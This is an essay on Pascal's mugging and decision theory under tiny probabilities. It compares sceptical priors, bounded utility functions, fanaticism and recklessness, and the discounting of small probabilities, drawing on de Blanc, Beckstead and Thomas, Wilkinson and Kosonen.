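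The post argues that we should maximize expected utility, and that in ethics utility has no limit, because helping twice as many people is twice as good. If some acts had infinite expected utility, we could no longer choose sensibly between them. We should therefore adopt a prior that excludes such acts, which also means penalizing very large finite effects. If the world fits this prior, we will choose well, and if it doesn't, "we were always doomed anyway". The prior still allows some acts that are unlikely to succeed, so a voter with a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election that matters to a million people can reasonably vote.

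The last step overlooks the possibility that the world contains very large finite stakes that an agent with a less sceptical prior could recognize and act on. Such an agent would not be doomed.

The post itself raises the more serious objection, that this is motivated reasoning because it starts from the choices we would like to be able to make and works back to what we should believe. The post answers that we accept Occam's razor in the same way. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally likely to begin with, the next toss is still as likely to be tails as heads. To learn anything from experience, we have to assume that simple patterns are more probable. We make this assumption because we want to be able to learn, since justifying it from experience would be circular.

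The comparison shows that every prior needs an unproven assumption. Still, people with different values can share Occam's razor, but not a prior that depends on how much good each of them could do. Take a physical theory on which our choices will determine whether 10³⁰ ants ever live. Under such a prior, someone who cares about ants would have to give the theory a credence of about 10⁻³⁰, while someone indifferent to ants could judge it by the evidence. If the first person stopped caring about ants, the theory would become credible to them. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry in his original post about penalizing hypotheses that require a lot of computing. That penalty would also block the mugger's argument, but it would give us a reason to think the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop.

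The post mentions a defence by Holden Karnofsky that starts from experience rather than choices. On this view, a person's experience of what their actions usually achieve justifies a prior centred on zero, perhaps a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The post questions whether everyday experience can tell us that much about sorcerers from other dimensions. A normal distribution is also far harsher than Hanson's penalty. It gives an effect 40 times the standard deviation a probability of roughly 10⁻³⁵⁰, so the Muggle's problem would arise even for much smaller claims that don't involve magic.

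One commenter asked what a dogmatist would think after waking up in what seems to be the biblical heaven and living there for thousands of years. With a prior of 0, they could never come to believe that it might last forever, however long they stayed. The post's author replied that the dogmatist could believe in an endless heaven, and needed to assign zero credence only to their own power to affect an infinite amount of good. The author added that a credence only describes how someone will choose. On this view, calling A more probable than B means that one would rather win a prize if A happens than if B does, and giving the mugger's claim a credence of 0 means that one will not be swayed by it.

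If Pascal's prior credence only describes his refusal, he isn't guilty of wishful thinking, but he also can't cite that credence to explain why refusing is rational.

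## Limits on utility and probability, set before or after learning

A sceptical prior protects Pascal by lowering his credence in the mugger's promise. Another defence puts an upper limit on utility, so that even 10¹⁸ happy days can't be worth more than that limit. A third has Pascal ignore any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold. But he may later discover that the world is much larger than he thought, or that something he had been ignoring is fairly likely. He then has to either keep the original limit or threshold or set a new one.

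### Utilities that never add up

There is also a mathematical case for limiting utility, which applies even without Pascal's mugging. If there are infinitely many possible worlds, expected utility is an infinite sum, which may not converge to a finite value. Suppose worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on have credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and utilities of 4, 16, 64. The products are 2, 4, 8, and their sum grows without limit. If every available act has a sum like this, an agent cannot use expected utility to choose between them.

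De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that expected utilities fail to converge for an agent with a prior like Solomonoff's whenever its utility function is computable and unbounded. The agent gives some credence to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations. These credences may shrink quickly down the list of hypotheses, but each must stay above a positive lower bound that a computer could calculate for that hypothesis.

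Given a numbered list of all programs, let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs prints. No computable function stays above B. If some computable function f did, we could write a program that finds its own place j in the list and prints f(j) + 1. That number would be larger than B(j), which is impossible because the program is one of the first j.

We can turn the program that prints B(j) into a hypothesis that matches everything observed so far and then delivers an outcome whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(j). The agent's credence in this hypothesis is at least 1/q(j), for some computable function q. Since B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j, infinitely many terms of the sum have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum cannot converge. With a bounded utility function, the sum always converges. Under such a prior, therefore, a computable utility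 function has well-defined expectations if and only if it is bounded.

Further evidence does not help, because the hypotheses in the proof already agree with the evidence. A second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the result to policies, using expected utilities conditional on everything the agent has done and seen. The result also holds before the first observation, so an updateless agent has the same problem.

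The 2009 proof assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc admits this is questionable, since people care about their families, not just their perceptions of them. He mentions other ways to avoid the proof's conclusion, such as considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no computer could calculate. The leverage penalty also avoids it, because a credence of at most about 1/B(j) in a stake of B(j) falls below every computable limit, which violates an assumption of the proof. But de Blanc thinks the simplest remedy may be to bound the utility function.

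### A limit that evidence cannot raise

If no outcome is more than M units better than any other, an agent should never give up c units for a chance smaller than c/M of a better outcome. Suppose Pascal thinks no future could be more than a million happy days better than another, and his credence that the mugger will keep his promise is 10⁻¹⁶. Any promise is then worth at most 10⁻¹⁰ days to him, so he keeps his wallet. If the mugger performs a miracle that raises this credence to 10⁻⁴, paying could be worth up to 100 days, and Pascal might reasonably pay.

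A bounded utility function protects the agent more firmly than a sceptical prior does, because surprising evidence can still multiply the expected stakes under such a prior but can never raise them above the function's limit, M. M has to be low enough, however, because with a limit of 10²⁰ days, Bostrom's mugger could still get the wallet at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶.

Any bounded utility function also leads an agent to turn down some attractive bets. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another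 day.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must have one of three unattractive features:

- Timidity: sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- Recklessness: for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however small, some larger payoff at that probability is better than the sure one.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

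For someone who maximizes expected value, having a bounded value function is the same as being timid about good outcomes, and having an unbounded one is the same as being reckless. A convenient bounded function, which turns up in forum discussions of the mugging, is

u(n) = 1 − exp(−n/N₀)

where n is the number of happy years, or of happy people, and N₀ sets the scale. The function is 0 when n is 0, 0.63 when n equals N₀ and 0.95 when n is three times N₀. It keeps rising towards 1 but never gets there, so more is always better. If N₀ is 10¹⁰ years, the dying person makes eleven swaps and then stops, with a 98.9 percent chance of 10¹¹ years. A twelfth swap would add less than 0.00005 to the utility of winning, which does not justify losing a tenth of a percent of the probability.

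Stopping there seems sensible, but the same flatness causes trouble in another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples. The agent gets a very long happy life if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. They suppose that the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is already extremely close to the upper limit. The agent would then refuse to increase the happy life from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ years if that added one second of misery on tails.

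### When the world turns out larger than expected

Let n now be the number of happy people who ever live, and let N₀ be 10¹⁰. An agent that thinks nobody else exists values adding a million people at about 0.0001. If it then learns that 10¹¹ people already exist, it values the same addition at about 0.0000000045. The value of any further gain has fallen by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, although the agent's utility function has not changed. If a coin is worth 0.000001 to the agent, it would spend the coin to add a million people before the discovery but not afterwards.

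With this function, a known number of other people reduces the utility of every gain in population by the same factor, so it doesn't affect choices between ways of adding people. Other bounded functions lack this property. If utility is n/(n + N₀), with N₀ = 10¹⁰, an agent who thinks that nobody else exists prefers 10¹⁰ people for certain, worth 0.5, to an even chance of 10¹² people, worth 0.495. If the agent knows that 10¹¹ people already exist, the sure option adds 0.008 and the gamble adds an expected 0.041, so it prefers the gamble.

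An argument by Beckstead and Thomas shows that the exponential function has a similar problem when the agent is unsure how many other people there are. Suppose that a distant galaxy, which we cannot affect, has a 0.1 chance of containing 3 × 10¹¹ people and is otherwise empty. One project would create 3 × 10¹¹ people here with probability 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and only if the distant galaxy is empty. Another would create 3 × 10²³ people here if the distant galaxy is inhabited. The second project would create a trillion times as many people, with two trillion times the probability. But the agent chooses the first, because it values the first at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the second at 0.1 × e⁻³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵.

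Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) makes a similar complaint about the past. It argues that people who refuse to stake everything on tiny chances must let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. It would be odd for a charity to consult Egyptologists before deciding whether to buy malaria nets. A defender of bounded utility might answer that the billionth work of art adds less to the world than the first, and that works made long ago count toward the total. That is plausible for art but much less plausible for saving people from malaria, which seems just as important however many people lived well in the distant past.

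An agent that discovers a large population might want to raise N₀. *Against Expected Utility*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical agent whose utility function levels off at about 1,000 lives, and which turns out to live in a world where it can save 1,000 lives wherever it had expected to save one. This agent would choose saving 1,000 people for certain over a 99 percent chance of saving 2,000. One commenter replied that the bound was far too low, but an agent that discovers this only after observing its world has to decide whether to change the bound.

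Changing N₀ is a real change of values and not just a change of units, because it can reverse a preference between two gambles:

| Scale | 10¹⁰ people for certain | A 10 percent chance of 10¹² people |
|---|---|---|
| N₀ = 10¹⁰ | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| N₀ = 10¹² | 0.010 | 0.063 |

The agent prefers the sure option with the smaller scale and the gamble with the larger one. If it foresees that a telescope will lead it to raise N₀ and take the gamble, then given its present values it has a reason to avoid the telescope, like the house-owner who turned down a free survey.

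The agent could avoid changing N₀ if its utility function depended on the size of the universe from the start. Let K be the number of people a universe can support, and let utility be 1 − exp(−n/K), where n is the number of people created. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to a small universe that can support 10¹⁰ people and a large one that can support 10²⁰. One plan creates 10¹⁰ people if the universe is small, and another creates 10¹⁹ if it is large. The first plan has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.32, and the second has 0.5 × 0.095 = 0.05. Anyone who describes raising N₀ as adjusting to the facts rather than changing values should be willing to accept this ranking before learning the size of the universe, but few people who care about the number of people would accept it.

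### Can the prior set the scale?

A commenter in a forum discussion of bounded utility described a civilization so large that its utility was close to the limit. With N₀ at 10¹⁰ and 4 × 10¹¹ people alive, losing half of them lowers utility by two billionths. Removing a one-in-100,000 risk of losing almost everyone raises expected utility by about one hundred-thousandth, which is thousands of times more. The agent would therefore sacrifice 200 billion people to remove a risk with an expected death toll of 4 million. The commenter added that anyone could get an enemy killed by persuading such an agent that the enemy posed a small threat to civilization.

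Someone replied that the problem disappears if the agent considers all possible universes and weights them by a simplicity prior. Utility would then level off at the real capacity of all the universes together, so no discovery about our universe would require a new scale. The proposal is attractive because the prior is fixed before the agent learns anything. Whether it works depends on when the agent applies the bounded function.

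If the agent applies the function to each universe and then averages the results, it is calculating ordinary expected utility, and somebody still has to choose N₀. Suppose the prior gives a credence of 0.99 to the small universe and 0.01 to the large one, and N₀ is set to the average capacity, about 10¹⁸. If the universe turns out to be large and contains 4 × 10¹⁹ people, the agent will again sacrifice half of them to remove a one-in-100,000 risk, because N₀ still suits the average of the two universes rather than the one the agent lives in.

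If the agent instead adds up the people in every universe, weighted by the prior, and applies the function to the total, the bound has no effect on its choices. Each policy produces a single total, and the function always rises with that total, so the best policy is the one with the largest total. If paying a mugger subtracts one life from the weighted total and adds 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100, the agent pays. De Blanc's theorem also applies to the total if the number of people is unbounded, so the sum may not converge.

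The prior can fix the scale permanently, but only in the sense that the agent refuses to revise it. An agent could instead treat the right value of N₀ as an unknown fact and learn about it, but it would then need a common scale for comparing functions with different values of N₀. Beckstead and Thomas also warn that if an agent handles uncertainty about values by taking expectations, any nonzero credence in a reckless theory makes the agent reckless too.

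### The case for recklessness

Wilkinson prefers to accept what he calls fanaticism, which is nearly the same as recklessness. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. This research has a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Most people would choose to prevent the malaria death, even if they value future lives highly.

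Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. He cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million. This is a good reason to be careful with small probabilities and not to rely entirely on intuition, but it doesn't support the view that we should multiply those probabilities by enormous values.

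His stronger arguments are about the problems with rejecting fanaticism. Besides the dependence on ancient Egypt, these often include failing to rank options as we already know we would if we learned more. An agent who conditionalizes and keeps a single bounded utility function avoids this last problem, because an act that will look better whatever the agent learns already looks better. An agent who changes N₀ after a discovery may not avoid it.

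Reckless agents have trouble with the same principle. A St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its expected utility is infinite. Suppose you hold one such gamble and can give up 1 unit to swap it for another, independent one. Once you learn your prize, you will want to swap, because any prize is finite and the new gamble's expected utility is infinite. But before you learn it, the swap is clearly bad, because the new gamble offers the same chances of the same prizes, minus 1 unit. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar gamble causes trouble for every reckless theory, not just expected utility theory.

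Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, uses such principles to argue both for and against fanaticism. One principle forbids preferring A to B if, for some question, you would not prefer A whatever the answer turned out to be. Another, called stochastic dominance, favours an option that gives at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of value. Together they imply that fanaticism is false. With a third principle, that people we can't affect should make no difference to our choices, they also imply that it is true, so the three principles are inconsistent. The third seems the easiest to give up, but only because the other two are so hard to deny.

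The standard axioms of expected utility also favour a bound on utility, at least if they apply to gambles with infinitely many possible prizes. One axiom, continuity, implies that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a gamble with a small enough chance of X, and Z otherwise, is worse than Y. But if X is a St Petersburg gamble, any chance of it, however small, has infinite expected utility, so no such gamble is worse than Y.

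On the other side, Kosonen shows that a bounded theory that values a population by adding up well-being can choose prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some people. Suppose 10¹¹ people can either have 1 unit of well-being each for certain, or let one fair coin toss decide whether they all get 3 units or nothing. The toss gives each person an expected 1.5 units, so it is the better prospect for everyone. With N₀ at 10¹⁰ units of total well-being, the sure option is worth almost 1 and the toss about 0.5, so the bounded theory chooses the sure option. Many people would also choose it, to avoid an even chance that everyone ends up with nothing, so this result is less damaging than the dependence on distant galaxies.

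The debate remains unsettled. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the argument about unaffected events against recent objections by Russell and Goodsell. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable because no acceptable theory can satisfy them in full generality.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The other defence leaves utility unbounded and ignores outcomes that are too unlikely. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in a 1714 letter that very small probabilities should count as zero. Beckstead and Thomas object that the simplest version depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is above any reasonable threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold,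 and an agent who listed them separately would ignore them all.

They propose a better version, tail discounting, which sorts outcomes by value, so that all the ways of having about ten happy years now count together. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent sets aside the best outcomes that together have less than a one-in-a-million chance, and likewise the worst. It then compares options by the expected value of the remaining outcomes and uses the extreme ones only to break ties.

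Either version must specify which probabilities to use. Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁶. The agent has a prior credence of 10⁻³ that a stranger will ask it for 1 unit, and of 10⁻⁸ that a stranger will ask, then return the payment and deliver 10⁷ units. Once a stranger asks, the agent's credence that he will deliver is 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵.

| | Credence in the reward | Does it count? | Value of paying, if small probabilities count | Value of paying, if the agent ignores them |
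|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the prior | 10⁻⁸ | No | about 0.099 | about −0.001 |
| By the posterior | 10⁻⁵ | Yes | about 99 | about 99 |

Without a threshold, both calculations favour paying, as the agreement theorem requires. With a threshold, the agent refuses when calculating with the prior but pays when calculating with the posterior, even though the stranger is not a predictor and the agent's acts affect neither whether he asks nor what happens in any other branch. The theorem fails here because its proof splits an expected utility into a separate sum for each observation, and the threshold can remove a term from the total but leave it in one of the separate sums.

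The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose wearing a seat belt on a single trip lowers a driver's chance of death by 10⁻⁷. A driver who considers each trip separately ignores this benefit because it is below the threshold, and leaves the belt off because it is uncomfortable. Over 50,000 trips, the belt lowers the chance of death by about half a percentage point, so a driver who chose a policy for life in advance would always wear one.

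The seat belt example is a reason to fix the threshold in advance, but doing so brings back the problem of Pascal's Muggle. Suppose the stranger opens the sky, to which the agent had given probability 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the agent now thinks there is an even chance that he will deliver the reward. Its prior probability of both seeing this and receiving the reward was still only 10⁻⁸. If the agent applies the threshold to the prior, it must refuse to give up 1 unit for an even chance of 10⁷. Later evidence cannot change this, because everything the agent could see from then on belongs to a part of the prior it has decided to ignore.

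Applying the threshold again after each observation avoids this, but it leaves the agent open to exploitation. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that gives it a 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ chance of 10⁹ units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Before the toss, its chance of winning is 0.75 × 10⁻⁶, which it ignores, so it pays 0.1 to exchange the ticket for one that pays 1 unit on heads. If the coin lands heads, the chance of 10⁹ is now above the threshold and worth 1,500, so the agent pays another 0.1 to change back. It then holds its original ticket and is 0.2 poorer. If the coin lands tails, it is 0.1 poorer.

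Kosonen considers this kind of money pump a difficult challenge for those who ignore small probabilities. One response she examines is resolute choice, in which the agent would stick to the ticket for 1 unit after the coin lands heads. That avoids the fees, but the agent would then be acting on probabilities from before the toss. A resolute agent who made its plans early enough would refuse the stranger even after he opened the sky. Foresight would also avoid the fees, as with the football ticket, but the agent would still prefer one ticket before the toss and the other after it.

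Even on a single occasion, the threshold is hard to place. With a threshold of one in a million, an agent who ignores small probabilities would accept 13,808 of the devil's swaps, because the chance of winning stays above the threshold until then. It would have traded a certain year of life for a chance of about one in a million. It would then suddenly refuse any further drop in probability, however tiny the drop or large the payoff. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post that defends discounting, tries to escape the paradox by applying the threshold twice. It assumes that each swap changes the probability by less than the threshold, and would otherwise use ordinary expected value. The devil's early swaps change the probability by about one in a thousand, so this solution doesn't cover them if the threshold is one in a million.

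Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts as fanatical as the ones it was meant to prevent or to cyclic preferences. A vague threshold might make the sudden change less arbitrary, but the agent would still have to decide whether to apply it before or after learning the evidence.

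*Against Expected Utility* proposes replacing the average with the median, the middle outcome when all possibilities are ranked by value and weighted by probability. Its agent uses the prior to choose a whole policy, to avoid inconsistent decisions. In the small offer, paying and refusing both have a median of 0, because nobody asks on nine evenings in ten. After somebody asks, paying has a median of −1 and refusing has a median of 0. The agent would therefore refuse if it used the posterior, but it is indifferent because it uses the prior. The median also ignores a 49 percent chance of a fortune. The post presents the proposal only as a first attempt.

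The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas by denying that we need a formula for such cases. It argues that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that we can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This is reasonable advice for someone facing the mugger in an alley, but that person still has to decide which values are huge and whether to use decision theory again if the sky opens.
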